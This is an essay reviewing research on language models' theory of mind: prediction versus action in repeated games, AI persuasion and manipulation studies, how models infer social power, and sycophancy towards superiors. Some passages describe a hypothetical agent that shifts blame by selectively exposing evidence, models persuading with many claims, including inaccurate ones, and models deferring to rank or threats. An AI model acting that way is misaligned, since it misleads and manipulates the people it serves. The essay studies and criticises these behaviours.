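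Leading models now often write out their reasoning before answering, whereas the lookback experiments examine a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model might write that Bob saw Carla fill the cup, then take its answer from that sentence instead of the original story. Researchers can read the sentence without a probe, but to test whether the model relies on it, they would still have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

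## Do models act on what they infer about people?

A model may accurately track what a colleague believes and still not use that information when it acts. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. In people the two usually go together, because someone who expects a partner to play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers can't assume this of language models, and that most benchmarks are broken because they test only prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between predicting and adapting the knowing-doing gap.

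### A partner who always plays rock

In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the number of points the model missed by not making the best reply:

regret = sum over all rounds of (points for the best reply − points earned)

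Six invented rounds show how a model can predict well and play badly:

| Round | Partner plays | Model predicted | Model plays | Points earned | Points missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | Rock | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock | Rock | Scissors | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | Rock | Rock | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Rock | Rock | Scissors | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |

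This model predicts five of the six moves correctly but misses 6 points, or 1 per round, the average for random play. If it had always played the move that beats its prediction, it would have tied the first round, won the rest and missed only 1 point.

Real models also predicted their partner's moves well but often failed to act on those predictions. Llama 2 70B Chat correctly predicted 92% of its partner's moves but missed out on 0.86 points per round. Acting on its predictions would have cut this to 0.12. Mixtral, another open-weight model, predicted 97% and missed out on 0.54. A simple learning program that keeps a table of past moves missed out on only 0.08. Several of the language models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the safest strategy against a clever opponent because it can't be exploited, but it wastes points against someone who only plays rock.

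The high prediction scores are weak evidence that a model understands its partner. After forty rounds in which the partner played rock, a program that continues text will naturally write "rock" again, whether or not it models the partner. When the researchers phrased the prediction as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. Part of the gap between prediction and play may therefore come from the difference between continuing a pattern and answering a question, rather than from a failure to act on what the model has inferred.

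Poor predictions can't explain all of it, though. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, the model still missed 0.24 points per round, almost three times as many as the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habit.

A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern. It missed only 0.07 points per round, but when asked for predictions it got 64% right. It did badly with some partners who respond to its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Against a partner who copied its moves in this game, the model predicted 89% of them but missed 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. Reasoning seems to have solved only the easiest version of the problem. All these models are open-weight and now old, so the results are weak evidence about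 current commercial models, but the distinction between predicting a partner's moves and acting well on those predictions is still useful for testing them.

### Taking turns

Many social situations reward coordination more than outguessing someone. In the game Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), if both players choose the same event, the one who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7, but if they choose different events, neither earns any.

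Suppose the partner takes turns, choosing the model's favourite event one evening and their own the next. A model that always chooses its favourite earns 10, 0, 10, 0, an average of 5. If it matched the partner's choice each evening, it would earn 10, 7, 10, 7, an average of 8.5.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Elif Akata and her co-authors found that GPT-4 could predict a partner's alternating moves but didn't adapt to them. It did adapt when they prompted it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In the final version of the study, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) added human players and report that this prompting also improved coordination with people. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

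GPT-4 seems to have failed because it didn't spontaneously use a prediction that was available to it. It applied the prediction only after the prompt brought it up. The same prompting didn't close the gap for the open-weight models that Riemer and colleagues tested, so it isn't a general remedy.

*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested somewhat later models, and all of them coordinated better in this game over repeated rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The two players are equals, so the game can't show how a model adapts to a superior.

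### The same task as a question and as an action

In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues looked for the gap in everyday stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and a shopper who can't see inside takes it to the till. The models of the time usually said correctly that she was unaware of the mould, but often failed to use this to predict that she would simply pay. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, this was already a failure of literal theory of mind, because the model only had to make predictions, not act on them.

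Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models on questions and actions with the same structure. The model gets a set of goals about what people should believe, and reaches them by moving people and objects between rooms. It can't persuade anyone in words. In one practice example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in reception. The solution has three steps:

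1. Bring Olivia into the break room along with the laptop, so that she sees it there.
2. Send her on to the cafeteria.
3. Take the laptop to reception while she is away and can't see it arrive.

In the question version, the model reads a story in which all this has already happened and answers questions about who believes what. It passes only if every answer is correct. The scores below are calculated from the published counts for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

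| Model | Passed as questions | Passed as actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the four models when tasks were presented as questions but lowest when they were presented as actions, and the overall ranking almost reversed between the two forms. GPT-5 did about equally well in both, but often on different tasks. It passed 74 tasks only as actions and 62 only as questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks presented as actions.

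The other three models may have struggled with planning rather than beliefs. They had to reach all the goals at once, and one careless move could let Olivia see something she shouldn't. Still, every model did better on goals about plain facts, such as where the laptop is, than on goals about what someone believes, so beliefs seem to add some difficulty beyond planning.

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the forty people who also did the tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the people could drag characters around a picture of the rooms and had to pass two practice tasks first. Their success also varied less than the models' did between settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception. The tasks had the same structure in every setting, so this variation suggests that models rely partly on associations with the words. Real colleagues may not follow instructions as reliably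 as the characters, who always went where they were told.

### Conversations with a goal

Sotopia, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests how models act in conversation. Two characters, each with a background and a private goal, talk until they agree, give up or run out of turns. A judge scores each on seven dimensions, including whether they reached the goal, kept their secrets, followed social rules and preserved the relationship. In the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals significantly less often than people did. Researchers have since used simulated conversations like these to train models as well as test them. The judge is usually another language model, which may reward a reply for sounding considerate while missing that the reply gave away a secret.

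*SocialEval* (Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses stories that branch depending on what the model does, and scores whether the model reaches its goal separately from the interpersonal abilities it uses to get there. The models tested did worse than people on both measures. They also preferred friendly behaviour, even when it kept them from reaching the goal. If a test scored only goals, this would look like poor social skill, though the model may have understood the situation and put kindness first. Whether that is a fault depends on the job. For example, someone who asks an assistant to negotiate their rent would probably want it to be slightly less accommodating.

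### Out-persuading the experts

Given these failures, models persuade people surprisingly well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

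Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the models by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They then had two long coaching sessions with a tool that showed them what the model would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their result then improved by 1 point, which could be chance.

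The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Much of the models' advantage came from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups in the study, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The models normally made about 37 such claims per conversation, and 12 when slowed down.

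That is strong evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because slowing a model down also changed how long people waited and how well understood they felt. At equal length and speed, the models were still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

### Does a persuader need to know the listener?

Someone who makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can persuade without knowing much about the listener, as long as a few of the claims suit most people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which this strategy should fail. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A over B and C. The listener knows only some of the facts and starts out preferring C, but will prefer B if the persuader reveals everything. The persuader can get the listener to choose A only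 by revealing a selection of facts that fits what this listener knows and values.

In one condition the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in the other the persuader had to ask. The listener was at first a bot that answered honestly, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. Later experiments used people playing an assigned role, and then people with their own views. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

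| Listener | What the persuader knew | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Listener's mind shown | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Listener's mind hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person in a role | Listener's mind shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person in a role | Listener's mind hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with own views | Listener's mind shown | 94% | 54% |
| Person with own views | Listener's mind hidden | 43% | 37% |

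In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance at persuading the bot. People asked the bot 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, whereas o3 asked fewer questions and revealed twice as many facts. When the targets were people playing a role, o3 still asked hardly any questions in the hidden condition, but it persuaded about half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same facts would have convinced the bot in 2% of those games.

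Human listeners were easier to persuade than the bot. They volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two proposals looked equally good to them, they could pick the one the persuader favoured, which the bot never did. They still never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning around the listener's mind. They acknowledge that o3 may have failed with the bot because it plans poorly in general, or because it is poorly suited to a partner that volunteers so little. The experiments with people are small, and the 94% figure comes from 18 games. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and GPT-5's success at arranging what people see suggests that later models may plan better, but confirming this would require running the hidden condition again.

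Persuading a stranger by text therefore doesn't seem to require a detailed model of that person. But the debaters and canvassers didn't know their listeners either, so these experiments don't measure how much such knowledge would help. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the models' advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. Research on tailoring messages is divided, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). A 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages written for someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while earlier work by Hackenburg's group found only small effects. General arguments may also work better for public policy than for disputes between colleagues. For example, a long list of facts about confidentiality is unlikely to persuade an impatient director who wants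 the salary figures.

### Manipulation and its benign relatives

Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by misleading people or getting around their judgment. A model that persuades by making many claims can easily do this, because false claims seem to persuade people too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also couldn't tell when a partner was unreliable, as their sense that it had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The companies that build and deploy the models are therefore mostly responsible for accuracy, and some of these companies may have a stake in the outcome.

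An agent can also mislead people without making a false claim. Slater and colleagues imagine an agent that has done something wrong and wants another agent to get the blame, so it makes the evidence against the other agent easy to find and leaves the rest hard to find. All the models they tested were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which they find somewhat reassuring. The reassurance is weak, because the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 and people showed the same pattern, probably because hiding things takes more planning. The tests also measure whether a model can create a false belief when told to, not whether it would choose to.

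The effects of a single conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to persuade them, but the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

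Defenders of this research reply that the same skills have good uses. A tutor has to find out what a student wrongly believes and choose an example that exposes the mistake. Slater and colleagues mention an assistant that points its user to the latest flight data so they realise a friend's plane will be late. In Helmholtz Munich's *AI meets game theory*, Akata hopes for systems that encourage patients to keep taking their medication.

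*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested an AI mediator with groups who disagreed about political questions. One model drafted statements for each group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose wording the members could share. Participants preferred its statements to those by human mediators, and the groups became less divided.

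The reply is right that a ban on modelling people's beliefs would also rule out good tutors and mediators, but that doesn't justify every kind of persuasive skill. Producing many claims quickly helps to change a stranger's opinion but is much less useful for teaching, where flooding a confused student with facts is a well-known mistake. Tutors need to ask enough questions to find out what the student is missing, a skill o3 lacked with the hidden bot. Developers could therefore try to make models better at asking questions without also trying to make them more persuasive.

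A tutor can also tell the student what it is trying to achieve, whereas most manipulation would fail if its aim were disclosed. Requiring disclosure is therefore sensible, but it may not protect people much on its own. In the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as written by AI has not made it less persuasive.

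## Can models tell who holds power over whom?

A director can get people to do things by persuading them, threatening them, promising them a promotion or counting on them to do what directors ask. An AI assistant has to work out how much power someone has and what kind it is, because a threat and a valid instruction call for different replies. The best models can tell from a conversation who is whose boss or parent about as well as people can, but they often disagree with people about who has more power in a scene. It is harder to say whether they reply differently to powerful people, because a large recent test of this treats bluntness as a sign of power.

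### Where power comes from

In 1959, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted power by its source into five bases. Raven later added a sixth, informational power. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) uses this classification to study films. The classification also fits the request for the draft salary figures.

| Base of power | What it rests on | In the salary case |
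|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Threats and punishment | The director can make life hard for the analyst |
| Reward | Benefits | The director can recommend the analyst for a promotion |
| Legitimate | A position or norm that people accept | The finance lead decides who may see the draft |
| Expert | Knowledge and skill | Colleagues trust the finance lead's judgment about pay |
| Referent | Admiration or loyalty | The analyst looks up to the director |
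| Informational | Control of information | Only the finance lead knows which figures will still change |

Of these, only legitimate power is authority, and the director's authority doesn't cover this file. An assistant that only ranked everyone from intern to director would miss that limit and send the draft.

In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew a simpler distinction between two ways of rising in a group. Dominance is influence through fear, such as fear of violence or of losing a job. Prestige is influence that people grant freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they respect. Henrich and Gil-White think prestige is unique to humans because it depends on learning from others. People defer to an expert in return for the chance to stay close and learn.

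*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates dominance with Henry Ford II, who humiliated his employees and reminded those who contradicted him that "my name is on the building", and prestige with the investor Warren Buffett, whom business leaders travel to Omaha to consult. The researchers gave groups of strangers a task and had the members judge one another afterwards. Both dominant and prestigious members were influential, according to ratings by the group and outside observers and a measure of whose behaviour changed the outcome. The others liked the prestigious members but not the dominant ones, so an observer who judged influence by popularity would have overlooked some of the most influential people.

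A person can use both strategies. Cheng and colleagues mention teachers, who control rewards and punishments but may also earn their students' respect. Researchers have found both strategies in North America and in small traditional communities elsewhere, according to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, though the theory has critics. Prestige isn't a reliable guide to who knows what, since *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that neither kind of rank was related to knowledge of the task.

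### How people recognise rank

*Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* found that 18-month-olds can infer who ranks higher without seeing anyone win by physical strength. In *Children's social evaluation toward prestige-based and dominance-based powerholders*, Amakusa, Meng and Kanakogi (2022) told five- and six-year-olds stories about pairs of powerful characters, one dominant and one prestigious. The children tended to choose the prestigious character as a friend and leader, and expected that character to get what both wanted.

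In *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?*, adults attributed more authority to a person who refused to help someone, while preschoolers ignored the refusal and went by height. Clothes are also a cue, and pedestrians are more likely to cross against the lights behind a jaywalker in a suit and tie, according to *Subliminal Priming Effects of Masked Social Hierarchies During a Categorization Task*. Cues also vary with culture. *Leaders in Interdependent Contexts Suppress Nonverbal Assertiveness* found that leaders of Japanese university clubs hold back assertive body language, so an observer who expects leaders to look assertive could pick the wrong person.

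An assistant that works by email has to judge who holds power from job titles, recipient lists and the wording of messages, which is easy to misread. It can't see people's clothes or body language.

### The weight of a request

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, explain polite wording by people's wish to protect face, their public self-image. Requests and criticism threaten face, and some threaten it more than others. With S for the speaker and H for the hearer, the weight of a request is:

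W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between the two, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. As the weight goes up, speakers choose more cautious wording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) lists four strategies, which for the salary draft might sound like this:

- Direct: "Send me the draft."
- Affirming the listener: "You always have these figures in good order. Could you send me the draft?"
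- Minimising the imposition: "Sorry to trouble you, but might I have a quick look at the draft?"
- Hinting: "This meeting would be so much easier with the figures."

Suppose each term in the formula runs from 0 to 5. These scores are invented, since the formula doesn't come with units.

| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director asks the finance lead for the draft | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
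| The analyst asks the finance lead for the draft | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| The assistant asks the director to contact the finance lead | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| The analyst asks a friend on the team for a stapler | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The director and the analyst want the same file from the finance lead, but the analyst has to ask more carefully because the finance lead has more power over the analyst than over the director. The assistant asks for very little, but it also has to ask more carefully than the director, so a blunt "Ask the finance lead" would be a mistake.

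Inferring power from wording is much harder. A curt message suggests that its weight is low for the sender, but any of the formula's three terms could be the reason. The director may feel powerful, may think of the analyst as a friend, or may not realise that the figures are sensitive. A deadline, which the formula leaves out, could also explain the tone.

Wording carries some information about who holds power. As Atif and colleagues report, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and co-authors studied requests on Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange in 2013 and found that powerful people tend to be less polite. A year earlier, they had found that people with less power tend to mirror the language of those with more. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations, most language models instead adapt their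 language to the other speaker regardless of rank.

### From Enron's emails to film scenes

Computers could infer something about rank long before today's language models. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, regulators published a large collection of its employees' emails. Jana Diesner and Kathleen Carley (2005) found that executives had distinctive positions in the network of who wrote to whom. In 2011, Philip Bramsen and colleagues used the language of the emails to infer who ranked above whom. Other researchers then distinguished rank from influence and from power over a particular situation, since the person in charge of a project isn't always the most senior.

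This work mostly concerned organisations and texts in English. To cover other languages and relationships, Atif and colleagues used films about everyday life. Their dataset, SocLens, has 38 scenes in French and 62 in Egyptian Arabic. Two native speakers of each language labelled every scene in that language, after a two-hour training session and two qualifying tasks. Their 15,836 annotations range from the characters' ages and jobs to the kinds of power the characters used. For each pair of characters, the annotators recorded who had more power in the scene, in their own view and in each character's.

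Atif and colleagues then gave the same task to six models, counting Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without video as two. The text-only models received the dialogue and summaries of the scene and the plot so far. The table compares two of the models with the annotators. In the first three columns, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column measures the overlap between labels, because a character can have several kinds of power. If one annotator chose "legitimate" and the other chose "legitimate" and "coercive", they would share one of two labels and score 0.5.

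| Who is compared | Relationship | Power difference | Status difference | Kinds of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French: Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| French: GPT-5.1 and people | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| French: the two people | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Arabic: Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Arabic: GPT-5.1 and people | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
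| Arabic: the two people | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

In Arabic, both models identified relationships such as "boss of" or "parent of" almost as consistently as people did, but their judgments of power agreed with people's only slightly better than chance. A single word like "Dad" can reveal the relationship, but power also depends on what happens in the scene. For example, a clerk who has found out the boss's secret may have more power than the boss during that conversation. Greater general ability doesn't seem to help much with judging power. In French, the much smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 0.35 on power difference, about the same as the two leading models, though it left some items unfinished.

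The annotators could also watch the films, which gave them an advantage over the text-only models. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on power difference when it had the video, at 0.33 in French and 0.20 in Arabic. These figures are hard to compare with the others because both video models gave usable answers for only 55.7% of the items. Gemini often skipped scenes with children, probably for safety reasons. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (2026), which had models infer how two speakers are related, found that current models also make limited use of the sound of a conversation.

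The human scores for each language come from just two people. If one of the French annotators had an unusual view of power, a different pair could have scored well above or below 0.57. The annotators also disagreed a good deal about power, especially in Arabic, so a model whose answer differs from theirs isn't always wrong. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that two people can't represent every reasonable reading of a scene. SocLens gives good evidence that models read power differently from these annotators, but it can't show precisely how much worse the models are than people in general.

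### When threats look like authority

When models disagreed with people about the kind of power, they most often relabelled coercive or reward power as legitimate power. Atif and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat control as if an institution had approved it. This could be dangerous in an assistant. If the director threatened to get the analyst fired unless the draft arrived in five minutes, the assistant might take the threat as proof that the director was entitled to the file.

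Part of this drift, however, comes from overlap between the categories. The models' instructions gave a manager who threatens to fire an employee as an example of coercive power, and a manager who offers a bonus as an example of reward power. Both managers also hold a formal position, which makes their power legitimate under the same instructions. A person labelling either scene could reasonably add legitimate power to the coercive or reward label. A model that chooses only legitimate power gives an incomplete answer, but it has still identified an authority present in the scene.

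Human annotators also disagreed about whether power was coercive or legitimate, mostly in one film about an abusive father, whose behaviour one annotator labelled as paternal authority and the other as domination. The instructions probably pushed models towards the first reading, because they gave "a mother making rules for her children" as an example of legitimate power. Testing whether models mistake threats for authority would require scenes in which a person makes a threat and clearly has no right to give the order.

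### Eight ways to ask the same question

Labelling a scene shows what a model can work out about power when asked. In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust to power when nobody mentions it. Their benchmark, C-ISA, has 4,000 messages in Chinese. The researchers wrote 500 neutral questions and had a model rewrite each in the voice of eight types of speaker, who combine high or low power, strong or weak emotion, and expert or novice knowledge.

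One of the neutral questions is about a product that was bought from a livestream and doesn't match its description. The Angry Boss calls the product junk and the model useless. The Arrogant Boss demands a solution within half an hour. The Desperate Engineer has measured the colour three times with a spectrophotometer. The Humble Student apologises for the intrusion and begs for guidance.

Six models answered every message twice, first with only the message and then with a system prompt that described the speaker and how to deal with them. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score across all models and types rose from 3.0 without the system prompt to 4.4 with it. Tian and colleagues call this gap social agnosia, after the condition in which a person can see an object but doesn't recognise it, though they stress that the term only describes behaviour. They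 think the models know how to adapt to people but don't do it without being told to.

The scores below are averages of the six models' published results, and the gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Speaker | Power | Emotion | Knowledge | Without instructions | With instructions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Boss | High | Strong | Novice | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Desperate Engineer | Low | Strong | Expert | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
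| Humble Student | Low | Weak | Novice | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Panic Novice | Low | Strong | Novice | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Arrogant Boss | High | Weak | Novice | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Academic Peer | Low | Weak | Expert | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Interviewer | High | Weak | Expert | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Angry Director | High | Strong | Expert | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

### What the instructions gave away

The second condition gave the models both information about the speaker and a strategy for answering. In the paper's example, the prompt for an angry speaker includes an instruction to be submissive and concise. A model that improves with this prompt may already have recognised the speaker's power without knowing that submission would score highly. The judge's criteria for the Angry Boss also reward obedience and brevity, so part of the gap reflects how well models follow instructions that resemble those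 criteria.

A third condition, in which the prompt said only that the sender was the user's boss, would have separated these explanations. Any improvement would have suggested that the models had missed the sender's rank. The NormAct experiments varied their hints in this way, and the exact rule helped considerably more than a general reminder. It isn't clear how much effect rank alone would have. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), models of equal ability responded to their assigned status, but when their abilities differed, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials regardless of its status.

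Instructions didn't always help, either. GPT-4o's average for the Interviewer went from 1.98 to 2.09 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 1.97 to 1.98, and neither model improved much with the Angry Director. These results give little reason to think that the models could already respond suitably to these speakers and only needed to be told to. Kimi-K2, however, averaged about 4.1 over the eight types even without instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that all the models mostly scored 1 or 2 in this condition.

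Some of the criteria are also debatable. An answer to the Angry Boss should apologise unconditionally and must not explain what went wrong, whereas an answer to the Angry Director loses points for apologising too much and should offer a defence backed by evidence. Some bosses do want an apology with no explanation, but others would be annoyed by it. A model scored the answers against these criteria, and the study reports no human scores.

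The paper's example of a good answer to a panicking person is worse. Someone writes that their heart is stopping and asks whether they are dying, and the model replies that they won't die and are only anxious. The model can't know that from a message. If the person is having a heart attack, a colder answer that told them to call an ambulance would be far better.

### Is power the problem?

Tian and colleagues conclude that the failures are worst with powerful speakers, and name the Angry Boss and the Arrogant Boss as the most severe cases in every model. Their heat map only partly supports this. The gap is large for the Angry Boss in all six models, but the Arrogant Boss has a much smaller gap than the Desperate Engineer, who has low power. In Kimi-K2, the gap for the Arrogant Boss is just 0.33. The average gap is about 1.2 for the four powerful speaker types and 1.6 for the four others.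 The detailed scores in the appendix give the same averages, so a misprint in the heat map doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Without instructions, powerful speakers got slightly worse answers than the others, with an average score of 2.9 against 3.1, but this difference depends heavily on the Angry Boss. Strong emotion has a clearer link with the gap, which averages 1.7 for emotional speakers and 1.2 for calm ones. Emotion doesn't fully explain the gap, though, since the Angry Director is both powerful and furious but has the smallest gap of all.

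In the paper's appendix, all six models gave the two bosses their shortest answers even without instructions, averaging about 130 tokens for the Arrogant Boss and 310 for the Angry Boss, compared with more than 600 for the Interviewer and the Desperate Engineer. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim that models give everyone answers of similar length unless instructed otherwise. The models were clearly responding to something in the messages, but it may not have been power. The researchers had the Arrogant Boss use phrases such as "be brief", and the Interviewer, who is also powerful but asks for explanations, got long answers.

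The other claim is that models answer the Angry Boss defensively, with long explanations and many negations, and that instructions reduce both. With instructions, the answers became much shorter, but the share of negations rose in GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.6 and fell only in the other three models. The share of negations is a crude measure of defensiveness, because a single "no" makes up a larger share of a short answer.

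A more basic problem is what "power" means in these messages. Before the test, GPT-5.2 read each message without being told the intended type, and the researchers kept only the messages for which it correctly identified power, emotion and knowledge. So at least one model could recognise the intended power when asked. This fits the idea that models can recognise more than they use, but GPT-5.2 wasn't among the models tested, and its prompt told it which cues to look for. It was to treat commands or challenging questions without polite markers as high power, and pleading or self-deprecation as low power. The people who checked the remaining messages judged whether they were coherent and plausible, but did not label power again.

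C-ISA therefore tests how models respond to a commanding tone. It counts a customer who shouts about a faulty product as powerful, though the customer may only be able to ask for a refund. By the same rule, a director who politely asks for a file would have low power. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* cites advice to have people check how models label politeness, and such checks matter even more when politeness is used to measure power.

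The benchmark shows that models often answer angry and desperate people in ways the judge rates as unsuitable, and that instructions can change this. Tian and colleagues also found large gaps for the Angry Boss in Grok-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, two models developed mainly for English. The Llama scores are doubtful, though, because most of the model's averages without instructions are below 1 on a scale that starts at 1.

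A direct test of whether a model can tell who holds power would keep the message the same and change the sender. "Send me the draft salary figures" could come from the director, the finance lead or an intern, and under C-ISA's rule all three would count as having high power. The assistant should send the file only to the finance lead, who owns it. Whether it should refuse the director more deferentially than the intern is a separate question.

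## Should a model treat people differently because of their rank, and does it?

Suppose an angry director wrongly tells the assistant that its salary forecast contains a mistake. Researchers disagree about what a good reply would be. Tian and colleagues' benchmark rewards a model for apologising to an angry boss unconditionally and without explanation. Researchers who study sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, would count that apology as a fault because the forecast was right. If the assistant would have defended the forecast to an intern, it also shows authority bias, which means giving a claim more weight because of the speaker's status even when the claim is no better supported.

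Judging a model's wording, content and willingness to act separately resolves much of the disagreement about rank. For example, an assistant can be more formal with a director than with an intern and still tell both that a forecast is right.

### What may change with rank

The reasons for adjusting wording to rank are mostly practical. People in many workplaces expect some formality towards superiors, and an analyst may suffer if their assistant writes bluntly to the director. Rank is also a rough guide to what people need, since directors often have little time. But interns can be in a hurry too, and they are usually less able to complain about rudeness. An assistant used by thousands of firms could also strengthen the habit of saving courtesy for the powerful. It seems reasonable to be polite to everyone and add formality where local custom calls for it.

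Careful wording can also weaken a warning. In January 1982, the co-pilot of Air Florida Flight 90 remarked several times during take-off that the instrument readings didn't look right, but gave way when the captain disagreed. The plane hit a bridge in Washington, and 78 people died. An assistant that tries too hard not to sound rude could understate a serious error in the same way.

An assistant can reasonably give people different content when they have different jobs. A director may need the total cost and the main risk, while an intern checking the spreadsheet needs the formula. The task justifies this difference, and rank is only a clue to what the task is. The assistant shouldn't give the two conflicting accounts of the facts or warn only one of them. Flattering the director is arguably worse than flattering the intern, because the director's decisions affect more people and the director's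 colleagues may already hesitate to object.

An assistant should take a person's rank into account when it carries relevant authority. A finance lead may be allowed to see draft salaries, and a director may have the right to approve a budget. A profession can matter too, because a question about drug doses is less worrying from a doctor. But anyone can claim a title in a message, and a genuine title doesn't make a harmful request harmless. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because an authority figure told them to, although many of them were visibly distressed. A model that faithfully copied human deference would also follow harmful orders from people in authority.

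An assistant that demanded proof from every director would be useless, so it has to take some claims on trust. How much it should trust a claim depends on the harm a false one could do, which is small when someone asks to book a meeting room and large when they ask for a payroll file.

### Flattery and unequal answers

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies' models should behave, both reject flattery. The Model Spec says that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. The constitution says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and lists equal and fair treatment among the values Claude should weigh. It also allows more latitude on medical questions when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people may pose as doctors. Under these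 rules, a model may be more formal with a director, but it shouldn't agree that a correct forecast is wrong.

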